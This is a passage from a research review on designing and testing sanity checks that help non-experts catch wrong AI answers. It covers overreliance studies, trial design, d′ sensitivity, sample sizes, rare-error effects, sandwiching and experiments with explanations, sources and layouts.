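Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several of these features on people using AI suggestions to make decisions about nutrition. People accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions with these features than with simple explanations, but they tended to like and trust a design less the more it helped them.

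The forced pause was also more helpful for people with a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy thinking hard. It may therefore do least for the people most inclined to accept any answer the model gives.

Relying less on AI is useful only if people get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with a model's advice. One version of the advice implied the answer but left people to work out the last step, another added a disclaimer, and a third highlighted the words the model was unsure of. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but people generally did not get better at deciding when to rely on the advice, which is hard to do without something to check it against.

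### The reader's part in a check

A developer who adds checks to a model's answers has to decide whether the model or the reader does the last step. If the model does everything and writes "Checked: the loan is repaid on time", the reader saves effort but can't tell a real check from a fake one. That statement would even be true over the 30 years assumed in answer (C).

If readers have to do the whole check themselves, many will skip it or make a mistake. A sensible compromise is for software to do the arithmetic while readers supply the facts and make the comparison. For the mortgage, the model could provide a spreadsheet with blank cells for the loan, rate and term, which readers fill in from the mortgage offer.

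A check hidden behind a "Verify" button would mainly help people who are already suspicious, and wrong answers often look normal. Placing the check beside the answer makes it easier to find.

A stronger approach is to ask the reader to do part of the check before seeing the answer. A borrower who worked out that a month's interest is £833 before seeing the payment would get some of the benefit of thinking first. But few people would put up with this for every question, so it is best saved for answers where a mistake could have serious consequences. These suggestions about where to place a sanity check are inferences from the studies above, which did not compare positions.

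Finally, the developer has to choose the wording, and concrete terms can make a large error obvious. For example, answer (A), £10,000 a month, comes to £3 million over 25 years, or 15 times the loan. This helps little with (B) and (C), which look like normal payments.

For these smaller errors, readers need to be told exactly what to compare. Respondents to Kelley and colleagues' survey preferred reminders to check results over statements that AI makes mistakes, but some wanted to know how to check, and one asked for ways to do it "quickly and easily". Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, while telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising. A question about the length of the loan shows a borrower where to look, unlike "Please verify important information", which leaves them to guess what might be wrong.

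## How to test whether a check helps non-experts

A reader may like a check, carry it out correctly and still accept as many wrong answers as before. To test a check, researchers can show people a mixture of right and wrong answers, give only some of the people the check, and compare which answers each group accepts. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used a design that could be adapted for this with few changes. Each of their 125 participants judged eight AI answers to difficult exam questions, half of them wrong. Each person saw the answers in one of five formats, such as the answer alone or the answer with the model's reasoning, but none of the formats was a sanity check.

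### Five groups

A trial of sanity checks also needs five groups. The table shows what each would see with answer (B), the mortgage payment of £1,500.

| Group | Text below the answer |
|---|---|
| Answer alone | None |
| Completed check | "A month's interest on the loan is £833 and an equal share of the loan is £667. Together they make £1,500, so the payment is within the limit. Check passed." |
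| Reader's check | "Divide 5% of your loan by 12. Divide your loan by the number of months in your mortgage offer. The payment should be less than the two results added together, because the debt shrinks as you repay it." |
| Explanation | "Interest of £10,000 a year for 25 years is £250,000. Adding the £200,000 loan and dividing by 300 months gives £1,500." |
| Sham check | "Over 300 months, £1,500 a month comes to £450,000. Dividing £450,000 by 300 gives £1,500. Check passed." |

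In this example, the completed check is marked as passed when the answer should fail. If the researchers corrected the verdict, almost everyone would reject the answer. But a model that found the failure would normally fix the answer before showing it, so most wrong answers that reach real users will come with checks marked as passed. The trial should therefore use the verdicts that models actually write.

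| Groups compared | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Reader's check and answer alone | The total effect of adding the check |
| Reader's check and completed check | Whether it helps to carry out the check instead of reading the model's report of it |
| Reader's check and explanation | Whether the check does more than the same amount of other text |
| Completed check and sham check | Whether readers respond to what a check tests or only to its appearance |
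| Sham check and answer alone | How much the appearance of a check changes people's readiness to accept |

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) provides a precedent for the sham group. It compared useful explanations with no explanation and with "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but tell the reader nothing useful. Equalising the time people spend is harder than equalising the length of the texts, which is easy. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment that disabled the decision buttons for five seconds and used a loading animation to equalise the wait between groups. A similar delay could make the explanation group spend about as long on each answer as people typically spend on the reader's check. Otherwise, the check might seem to help only because it slowed people down.

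Each person should see only one format, because someone who has learned from a check to compare a payment with the monthly interest may keep doing so after the check is removed.

### Confirming that participants are non-experts

Researchers need to test both whether participants can do the arithmetic and whether they could have produced the answer themselves. Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but were unlikely to solve the problems. Before showing each AI answer, the researchers asked participants whether they knew the answer immediately, might solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. Participants who claimed to know the answer gave their own before seeing the AI's.

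These ratings are useful, but people can misjudge their own ability, so a short test at the start would be more reliable. For the mortgage question, the researchers could ask participants to work out the payment on a different loan with a calculator, and exclude anyone who gets close to the right answer. The test should not be multiple choice, because someone guessing between two options will be right half the time. A few sums with percentages would show whether the remaining participants can do the arithmetic.

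Researchers should make the exclusions before they assign people to groups. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had to make theirs afterwards. They studied whether people could answer hard questions with help from an unreliable model, with five participants on each of two tasks. On each task, one person did far better without help than the other four (84% against an average of 57% on one task, and 89% against 49% on the other). The researchers left both people out of the results, and acknowledge that this made it harder to observe cases where the model's help fails.

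### Natural and seeded errors

A natural error is one that a model made by itself. Researchers collect these errors by running models on many questions and having experts mark the answers. The errors are realistic, but good models make few of them. If a model is right 99% of the time, finding 50 wrong answers takes about 5,000 questions.

A seeded error is one that researchers add on purpose, for example by changing 25 years to 30 to produce answer (C). Seeding gives them as many errors of each kind as they want, but the errors may be easier to spot than real ones, as happened with the faulty programs described earlier. The studies reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues include both seeded and real errors. Liu and colleagues seeded the false information in their study, while in the study by Bean and colleagues, people asked models for medical advice and encountered whatever errors the models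 made.

A trial can use both kinds and report them separately. If a check works much better on seeded errors, they were probably too easy.

Seeding can also make the check look better than it is. Suppose a model answers £1,169 and writes a check, and the researchers then change the answer to £1,500. The model solved the problem correctly, so its check won't repeat the mistake, as a check by a model that had made the mistake itself often would. To avoid this, the researchers can give the model the faulty working as if it were its own and then ask it to write the check.

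### Errors the check can catch and errors it can't

Before the trial, someone should carry out every check exactly as written and record which wrong answers fail. With the mortgage bounds, (A) and (B) fail while (C) and (D) pass. The researchers should analyse these two groups separately, because a check may help readers with wrong answers that fail it but do harm with those that pass. For example, a reader who might have questioned £1,074 may stop doubting it once it passes.

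Suppose readers without the check reject half of all wrong answers, whether or not the check could catch them. With the check, they reject 80% of the wrong answers it can catch but only 30% of those it can't. If the trial has equal numbers of each, overall detection rises from 50% to 55%, which looks like a small benefit. If only a fifth of the errors are catchable, detection falls to 40%. The overall figure therefore depends on the mixture of errors the researchers chose. If they report the two rates separately, developers can estimate the check's effect for the mixture their own models produce.

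The researchers should sort the errors the same way for the groups that never see the check. Otherwise they would compare one group's results on catchable errors with another group's results on all errors.

### Why detection alone is misleading

A reader who rejects every answer has a perfect detection rate, and a reader who accepts every answer raises no false alarms, but neither is telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers need a measure that combines the two rates, and the usual one is sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"):

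d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where

- H is the share of wrong answers the reader rejects (the detection rate);
- F is the share of right answers the reader rejects (the false-alarm rate);
- z converts a share into a position on the normal bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1.

A reader who can't tell right answers from wrong ones rejects both equally often and has a d′ of zero. A second number, the response bias c, measures their general readiness to accept:

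c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A positive c means the reader leans towards accepting answers, and a negative c means they lean towards rejecting them.

| Reader | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a check | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| More suspicious | 65% | 32% | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| Helped by a check | 65% | 20% | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | −1.38 |

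For the reader helped by a check, z(65%) is 0.39 and z(20%) is −0.84, so d′ is 1.23. The suspicious reader catches just as many errors but is hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the reader without a check. A general warning that "AI makes mistakes" might make readers suspicious in this way.

The last row needs a correction, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of answers. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. If the reader in the last row judged five answers of each kind, both rates become 5.5/6, or 92%, and d′ is zero. With so few answers, even a perfect reader would score only 2.77. It is therefore better to estimate d′ for a whole group with a statistical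 model that allows for differences between people.

Papers can define hits and false alarms differently. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct advice and a false alarm means accepting incorrect advice. This gives the same d′ but reverses the sign of c. The paper also counts only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI, so its rates aren't directly comparable with those from a trial that counts every answer.

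Palod and colleagues report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but they warn that someone who rejects every answer would score best. False trust also depends on the share of all answers that are wrong. For the reader helped by a check, it is 30% if half of all answers are wrong and 0.4% if one in a hundred is.

### Other outcomes

To learn why a check doesn't help, researchers can record suspicion, attempts to check, successful checks and reliance separately, as Blanchard and colleagues recommend. If participants type their figures into boxes on the screen, the researchers can see who tried the check and who got the right result. Someone who gets the right result, sees that the answer fails the check and accepts it anyway probably needs clearer wording, whereas someone who makes an arithmetic mistake needs a simpler check.

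Researchers should record how long the check takes, because people will skip a slow one. They should time it on right answers as well as wrong ones, since most answers in real use are right.

Participants can report their confidence as the probability that each answer is right. The Brier score is the squared difference between this probability and the truth, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% sure of a wrong answer scores 0.81, someone who is 60% sure scores 0.36, and saying 50% every time gives 0.25. Measuring confidence can reveal harm that acceptance rates miss, for example if a sham check makes people surer of wrong answers they would have accepted anyway.

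Palod and colleagues paid participants $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement, to give them a reason to think about the answers. Paying the same for accepting a right answer as for rejecting a wrong one avoids pushing people towards accepting or rejecting.

### How many people the trial needs

Suppose readers catch 50% of wrong answers without a check, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of judgements of wrong answers needed in each group is

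n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.5)² ≈ 166

The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The second bracket measures how much individual judgements vary, and the last one is the difference the researchers hope to find.

The formula assumes the judgements are independent, but judgements by the same person tend to be alike. If each person judges five wrong answers and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, the number of judgements needed per group rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4, to about 233. Dividing by five gives 47 people per group, or 235 in all. Each person should also judge about five right answers so researchers can measure false alarms.

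Several things can raise this number:

- **Several comparisons.** Testing five comparisons gives chance five opportunities to produce a false result. Using a threshold of 1% for each one raises the number to 70 people per group.
- **Small differences.** If the completed check raises detection to 60% and the reader's check to 65%, telling the two apart takes about 411 people per group.
- **Errors the check can't catch.** If these make up half of the wrong answers and the check has no effect on them, the average rise is only 7.5 points. Detecting it would take 689 judgements per group instead of 166, which is another reason to analyse catchable errors separately.

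Questions also differ in difficulty, often by more than people differ in ability. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 106 people use online research to judge a model's answers to 48 questions. The spread between questions was about three times the spread between people (0.85 versus 0.29, on a scale based on the odds participants gave to the correct answer). If everyone in a trial sees the same five wrong answers, the result may depend on which five the researchers picked, and recruiting more people won't fix that. Palod and colleagues gave everyone the same four questions and drew four more at random from a larger set.

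The formula leaves out these differences, so 47 is a minimum. A better method is to simulate thousands of sets of results, with realistic differences between people and questions, and count how often the planned analysis finds the effect. Recchia and colleagues chose this study's size by simulation. They also published their analysis plan in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing whichever outcome looks best. The plan should include a simpler fallback analysis, because in an earlier study they could not fit some of the complex models they had planned to the data.

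### When errors are rare

Making half of the answers in a test wrong is efficient, but real users may see one wrong answer in a hundred. Experiments on visual search suggest that people are more likely to miss rare targets. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for radiologists, airport security staff and drivers, so experience doesn't prevent the effect.

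The main reason seems to be a change in response bias. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that people who search for rare targets want more evidence before they report one, while their sensitivity changes little. The reader helped by a check rejects 65% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If that reader becomes more willing to accept answers and c rises by 0.5, they will reject only 45% of wrong answers and 9% of right ones, although d′ is still 1.23.

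Attention may matter too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander.

It is unclear how far this applies to AI answers. Several studies discussed by Caruso and colleagues found the effect only when people learned after each response whether they had been right, and AI users often don't find out for a long time. But the effect can also occur without feedback. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports that students looking for cancerous blood cells missed 51.1% of them when only 10% of the images showed one. The students had no feedback in the main part of the experiment, but they knew the proportion.

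The rarity of mistakes may also affect a clear-cut check less than a visual search. A £10,000 payment is above the £1,500 limit no matter how rarely models make mistakes. The greater danger is probably that people stop doing the check.

Researchers can test how well a check works when errors are rare by making one answer in 20 wrong. If each person judges 20 answers, the trial needs 166 people per group, or 3,320 judgements, about seven times the 470 needed when half the answers are wrong. With one wrong answer in a hundred, it would need 16,600 judgements. A sensible plan is to test all five formats with half of the answers wrong, then run a second trial with rare errors that compares only the best check with the answer alone. Researchers should tell participants in the second trial roughly how reliable the model is, but give them no feedback after each answer.

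### Habituation and field trials

People may do a check carefully the first few times and then start to skip it. A single session can't show this, so some trials need to last for weeks. Recchia and colleagues spread their 48 questions over several weeks, which suggests paid participants will stay that long. Researchers should spread the wrong answers evenly over the trial and track how many checks people complete and how many errors they catch. If people still complete the checks but catch fewer errors, they have become careless, and a shorter check may not help.

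Asking people to judge answers also makes them more alert than usual. Blanchard and colleagues point out that chatbot users are normally trying to get something done, and that people seldom question whether a statement is true unless prompted. A more realistic trial would ask participants to use the answer, for example to choose a home they can afford, and let them report any problems they notice.

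The most realistic test is a field trial, in which a developer gives the check to a random half of its users. Experts would mark a sample of the answers to find the natural errors, and the developer would compare how often users in each half questioned or corrected those errors. Blanchard and colleagues found that such studies are rare. One difficulty is that experts would have to mark many answers, again about 16,600 per group at a 1% error rate.

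Planting errors in the answers would reduce this work, but someone might sign a mortgage because of one. A safer option is to include practice answers and reveal immediately whether they were right. These can change how people treat real answers, as Epping and colleagues showed with 290 people on an app for labelling medical images. A third of the images were test items with feedback, and 20% of the others showed a cancerous cell. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the test items from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

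Both halves of a field trial should therefore get the same practice answers. A developer also shouldn't assume that planted errors will keep people alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding test images to breast screening did not improve detection compared with having a second person read each scan.

### Sandwiching

A trial can also test whether non-experts with a model's help come close to expert performance. Ajeya Cotra proposed an approach called sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Sandwiching uses a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts score the result at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get a model to give only sound health advice,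 which doctors would assess.

Experts must stay out of the trial until the end, because real users won't have them. If a mortgage adviser writes the checks, the result shows how well the adviser's checks work. The trial shows whether a model can help people by itself only if the model writes the checks.

Bowman and colleagues tested a simplified version in which people discussed multiple-choice questions with a model, and an answer key replaced the experts. On exam questions from many subjects, people scored 57% alone and the model scored 66% with the best prompting method they tried. Together they scored 75%, closing about 40% of the gap between the model and an estimated expert score of 90%. But only four people remained in each task after exclusions, and they learned the correct answer after every question, which real users usually don't.

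Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people were right less often on the exam questions when they had more than one exchange with the model. They suggest that participants may have done well by answering what they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. In their own first study, 192 people faced questions on law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban, for which few could rely on prior knowledge. People who had discussed the questions with the model were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting its every answer.

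A second study tested something closer to sanity checks. All 106 participants saw the model's answer to each question and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also got a list of things to look up, written by the model. For each wrong answer, experts had confirmed that the list included at least one item likely to help. People with the lists were right 73% of the time and those without 74%, so having a list that could help them catch an error wasn't enough to make people more accurate.

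Trials of checks should compare them with accepting every answer. When half of the answers are wrong, accepting everything scores 50%, while a reader who catches 65% of errors and wrongly rejects 20% of right answers scores 72.5%. When only 1% are wrong, the same reader scores about 80%, while accepting everything scores 99%. This comparison makes the check look worse than it is if a rejection only leads to a second look, so participants should be able to choose "check again" as well as "accept" and "reject".

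Real non-experts can be hard to find, and one commenter on Cotra's post suggested simulating them by giving capable people too little time or information. This works less well for testing sanity checks, because someone who knows how mortgages work may recognise an absurd payment at once, even in a task like the 45-second one described earlier.

### Simulated readers

Researchers can improve a trial before it starts by testing it on language models that simulate participants, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a system that gives a draft study to 50 simulated people with different backgrounds and examines their reasoning for signs that they misunderstood a question. In a trial of checks, this might reveal that some readers take "the loan" to mean the amount they still owe instead of the amount they borrowed.

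Simulated users are much less reliable for predicting results. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared them with 50 people who saw the start of an AI answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. In the better-controlled of two tests, the best model's reliance rates were off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects, such as law and mathematics, were off by 8.3 points. Assuming no differences would have given an error of 4.6 points, and repeating the study with new people would have given about 3.5. The models were open-weight and had at most 72 billion parameters, so stronger ones may do better.

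Simulations also tend to exaggerate effects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes two large comparisons in which simulated results correlated moderately to strongly with human results, but the models overestimated the effects. A sample size based on simulated results could therefore be too small. If a check raises detection from 50% to 75% in simulation, the sample-size formula gives only 55 independent judgements per group. If it raises detection only to 65% among real readers, a trial of that size would have about a 36% chance of detecting the improvement.

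A null result from simulated readers is no more reliable than a positive one. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports an experiment in which two models judged cases with no explanation, a real explanation or a placebo, and their accuracy did not differ significantly across the three formats. People might still respond differently to each format. Simulations also don't capture the boredom people may feel after weeks of use, so researchers need human participants to measure whether a check helps and whether people keep using it.

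## What experiments with explanations and interfaces have found

The experiments in this section tested explanations, links to sources, extracts from documents and different ways of setting out a solution. None of them gave lay readers a sanity check to carry out on an AI answer, such as a bound or a substitution, so the evidence is indirect, but it shows what people do when they have more than the bare answer to go on. The tasks ranged from exam problems that few participants could solve to school arithmetic that all of them could, and how much people could verify varied just as widely.

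### Exam problems that readers could not solve

The study by Palod and colleagues, whose design the previous section describes, is at the difficult end. Its mathematics, physics and chemistry problems came from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, and the answers came from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each group of 25 people saw one of five formats:

- the answer alone;
- a one-sided explanation, in which a model argued that the answer was correct, whether or not it was;
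- a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against the answer;
- the reasoning trace, which is the full text R1 wrote while working on the problem;
- a summary of that trace, similar to what many chatbots show.

| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
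| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 |

d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, is calculated from the two acceptance rates. The paper gives slightly different accuracy figures in different places, including 53.8% and 53.1% when people saw only the answer. The table uses the figures that match the acceptance rates.

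In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the reasoning trace judged as many answers correctly as people who saw the two-sided explanation. They also had a slightly higher d′, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. The two groups differed in their readiness to accept answers, with the trace group accepting more right and more wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. With both the two-sided explanation and the summary, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone. The margins were smaller for the summary, but the paper is wrong to describe the two-sided format as the only one with this effect.

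The samples are too small to rank the formats. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could move each d′ by about 0.36 in either direction. By the formula in the previous section, a trial would need about 730 judgements of wrong answers per group to reliably detect a fall in acceptance from 54.2% to 46.9%.

In the paper's statistical model, two differences significantly favour the two-sided explanation. People judged more answers correctly with it than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and accepted fewer wrong answers than with the one-sided explanation (p = 0.017). But these are the only two of 12 comparisons of people's judgements that pass the usual 5% threshold, and neither would pass the stricter threshold of about 0.4% that corrects for running 12 tests. The two-sided explanation could also be up to twice as long as the one-sided one, so people may have spent longer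 thinking about the answer.

Participants were closest to a lay reader's position when they had said they could not solve the problem. They then judged 58.9% of answers correctly with the trace, 57.0% with the summary, 56.7% with the two-sided explanation, 51.2% with the one-sided explanation and 46.7% with the answer alone. When participants said they knew the answer immediately, they were right 80.0% of the time with the answer alone but only 61.5% with the two-sided explanation. Few judgements fall into this category, but arguments on both sides may have made some people doubt what they knew.

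### Feeling that an explanation helps

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They found the one-sided explanation helpful most often (83.0% of the time) and the reasoning trace least often (56.5%), although they had judged slightly more answers correctly with the trace.

People accepted about 84% of the wrong answers when they found the trace helpful and about 22% when they didn't, as calculated from the published percentages. Some of this gap may arise because people rated the trace after judging the answer, and someone who had just rejected an answer might be reluctant to call its reasoning helpful. Even so, a developer who chose explanations based on users' helpfulness ratings could easily pick the ones that make wrong answers convincing.

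In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people AI recommendations with either ordinary or deliberately misleading explanations. People reported nearly as much trust in wrong answers with misleading explanations as in right answers with ordinary ones. The most effective misleading explanations resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and authoritative evidence such as citations or statistics. People were more vulnerable when tasks were hard, and more vulnerable in subjects such as medicine and business than in mathematics and law.

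### What a bound could have added

A problem in Palod and colleagues' study shows how a two-sided explanation differs from a sanity check. It asks for the integral of x²·cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, which is the area under that curve. The four options are about 0.47, 4.47, 5.06 and 14.68, and the model correctly chose 0.47.

The argument against this answer was that someone might misapply a symmetry rule or make an error in the integration. A reader who can't do the integral has no way to tell whether either happened. The same warnings would apply to almost any answer to the problem, right or wrong.

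A bound would have been more useful. Anyone who plots the curve will see that it never rises above 0.42. The region is 3.14 wide, so its area must be less than 0.42 × 3.14, or about 1.3. This rules out the other three options. The reader needs to know that an integral measures an area, which many high-school graduates have learned, but not how to calculate one. The published explanations of this problem, including the two-sided one, don't mention the size of the area.

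### Sources and contradictions

Factual questions are easier to verify, at least when the answer comes with a link to a reliable source. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. Everyone saw some AI answers with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers asked people not to search the internet themselves.

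| Added to the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct final answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 0.15 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers chose surprising facts that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. The comparison between formats is therefore more informative than the overall scores.

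Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources alone made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

Most of the 308 participants (189) never opened a source link, and only 45 opened at least one in each of the four tasks that had them. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a link, compared with 24.2% if they had links but didn't open any and 19.5% if they had none. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful. Those who clicked also spent longer on each question, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1.

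People who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but people had to find the fact that settled the question and compare it with the answer. This suggests that a link helps less than a check that names the exact fact to compare.

Some participants did make such a comparison without prompting. One question asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta wrongly answered "yes", but its explanation gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Several participants pointed out the contradiction, since those figures put Brazil's share at just under 50%.

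This is the closest that any of these experiments came to a sanity check. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction that people could have noticed, yet people still accepted 69.7% of the answers with these explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not choose which explanations would contradict themselves, so part of the difference may be because those three questions were easier. A model could have added an instruction such as "Divide Brazil's population by South America's. The result should be more than 0.67."

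Readers can use contradictions to catch an answer only when it disagrees with its own explanation. If Theta had also given Brazil's population as 300 million, the division would have come to 70% and the reader would have seen no contradiction. To catch a mistake like that, or the one in answer (B), the reader needs a reference point from outside the answer.

### Asking the model more questions

Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. Each person tried three questions, then tried them again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling the model it was wrong.

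In the first round, ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up with the same wrong answer in 9 of them. After the follow-up prompts, people gave the same answer as in the first round in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

Sources were more useful than repetition. Across both rounds, people gave the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT in 11 cases, and in 7 of these they had checked sources. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, an error that people could find by looking up the size but not by redoing the doubling. One participant accepted the answer at first, then found the mistake by checking a source.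 Answer (C) has a similar error, since the model does the right calculation but uses 30 years instead of 25.

The numbers are tiny, and people always did the second round after the first, so practice may have affected the results.

### Extracts from a source or another AI's verdict

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) removed the need to search for the right passage. They asked 162 US adults to check 15 facts that an AI system had taken from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong because the researchers had told a model to give plausible but incorrect answers.

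One group could read the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a search program had ranked as most relevant. The third saw an explanation from a language model, which the researchers introduced as a different AI that would check whether the answer was correct. They had actually told this model to justify every answer, but it sometimes objected to a wrong one, and the researchers left those objections in.

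| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 91% | 26% | 85.7% | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 83.1% | 33 seconds |
| Explanation | 98% | 60% | 80.8% | 25 seconds |

The acceptance rates in this table follow from the published accuracy and overall acceptance figures, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong.

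Overall accuracy differed only slightly between the groups, and not significantly. But people with the explanation accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people with the paragraphs. They also rated the system that had extracted the facts as more trustworthy, at 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.3. They were no less confident in their own judgements.

The values of d′ are also similar, at about 2.0 for the whole article, 1.9 for the paragraphs and 1.8 for the explanation. The last value is rough because d′ changes quickly when a rate is close to 100%. The explanation therefore seems to have made people much readier to accept answers rather than worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This readiness is harmless if accepting a wrong answer is no worse than rejecting a right one, but dangerous if the reader is about to act on the answer.

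People who saw the paragraphs rejected 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for people with the whole article, perhaps because the paragraphs sometimes left out information people needed. If only 10 in every 1,000 facts were wrong and people behaved in the same way, those with the paragraphs would catch 8 of the wrong facts but reject about 157 right ones. Those with the explanation would catch 4 and reject about 19. Anyone who designs a check around an extract should therefore tell readers what to do if the extract doesn't mention the fact, such as opening the full document.

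The three groups were about equally accurate on single facts, such as where a study took place, but differed on lists and summaries. For example, one article described how leaving food out for predators had protected the nests of the capercaillie, a large grouse. The correct summary said that the share of nests lost to predators had fallen from 53% to 22%. The wrong one said that breeding success had risen by 35%, which sounds just as plausible. A reader can check these numbers against the right paragraph, but not against a justification alone.

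In this experiment, people who saw the explanation could not open the article, so it is unclear how much of the result came from adding the explanation and how much from removing the source. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people still accepted more wrong answers when they had both an explanation and sources than when they had sources alone.

### Setting out a solution so that mistakes are easier to see

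Another experiment kept the kind of solution the same and varied only the layout. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested four layouts on 125 undergraduates, who each judged ten solutions to school-level word problems. One layout was plain text. The other three put the problem and a list of its key numbers beside the solution, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared. Of these three, one showed the steps as highlighted text, one as lines of simple computer code, and one as a diagram with arrows from each quantity to the next.

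| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step found | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 65 seconds |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 60 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 58 seconds |

Zhou and colleagues call the first column an error detection rate, but each person saw nine wrong solutions and one right one. Someone who rejected everything would score 90%, higher than any group did. One right solution per person is also too few to measure false alarms well. They chose this mixture to cover nine types of error without tiring people out.

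The diagram seems to have helped people detect wrong solutions. Even if everyone in the plain-text group misjudged the right solution and everyone in the diagram group judged it correctly, the plain-text group would have caught 82% of the wrong solutions and the diagram group 84%. The real gap is probably larger. People with the diagram were also much better at finding the faulty step, which a general readiness to reject solutions can't explain.

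All three interactive layouts were significantly better than plain text on both measures, but not significantly different from each other. The differences in time were not significant either. The paper gives identical overall test results for accuracy, faulty steps and time, probably because of a copying error, so the separate comparisons between layouts are better evidence.

The nine types of error included mistakes in calculation, formulas, copying values from the problem and converting units. The layouts did not differ significantly for any single type. But each person saw only one error of each type, so there were only about 31 observations per type in each group. Detecting a rise from 73.5% to 85.6% would take about 170 per group. The study therefore can't show whether a better layout helps people catch unit errors.

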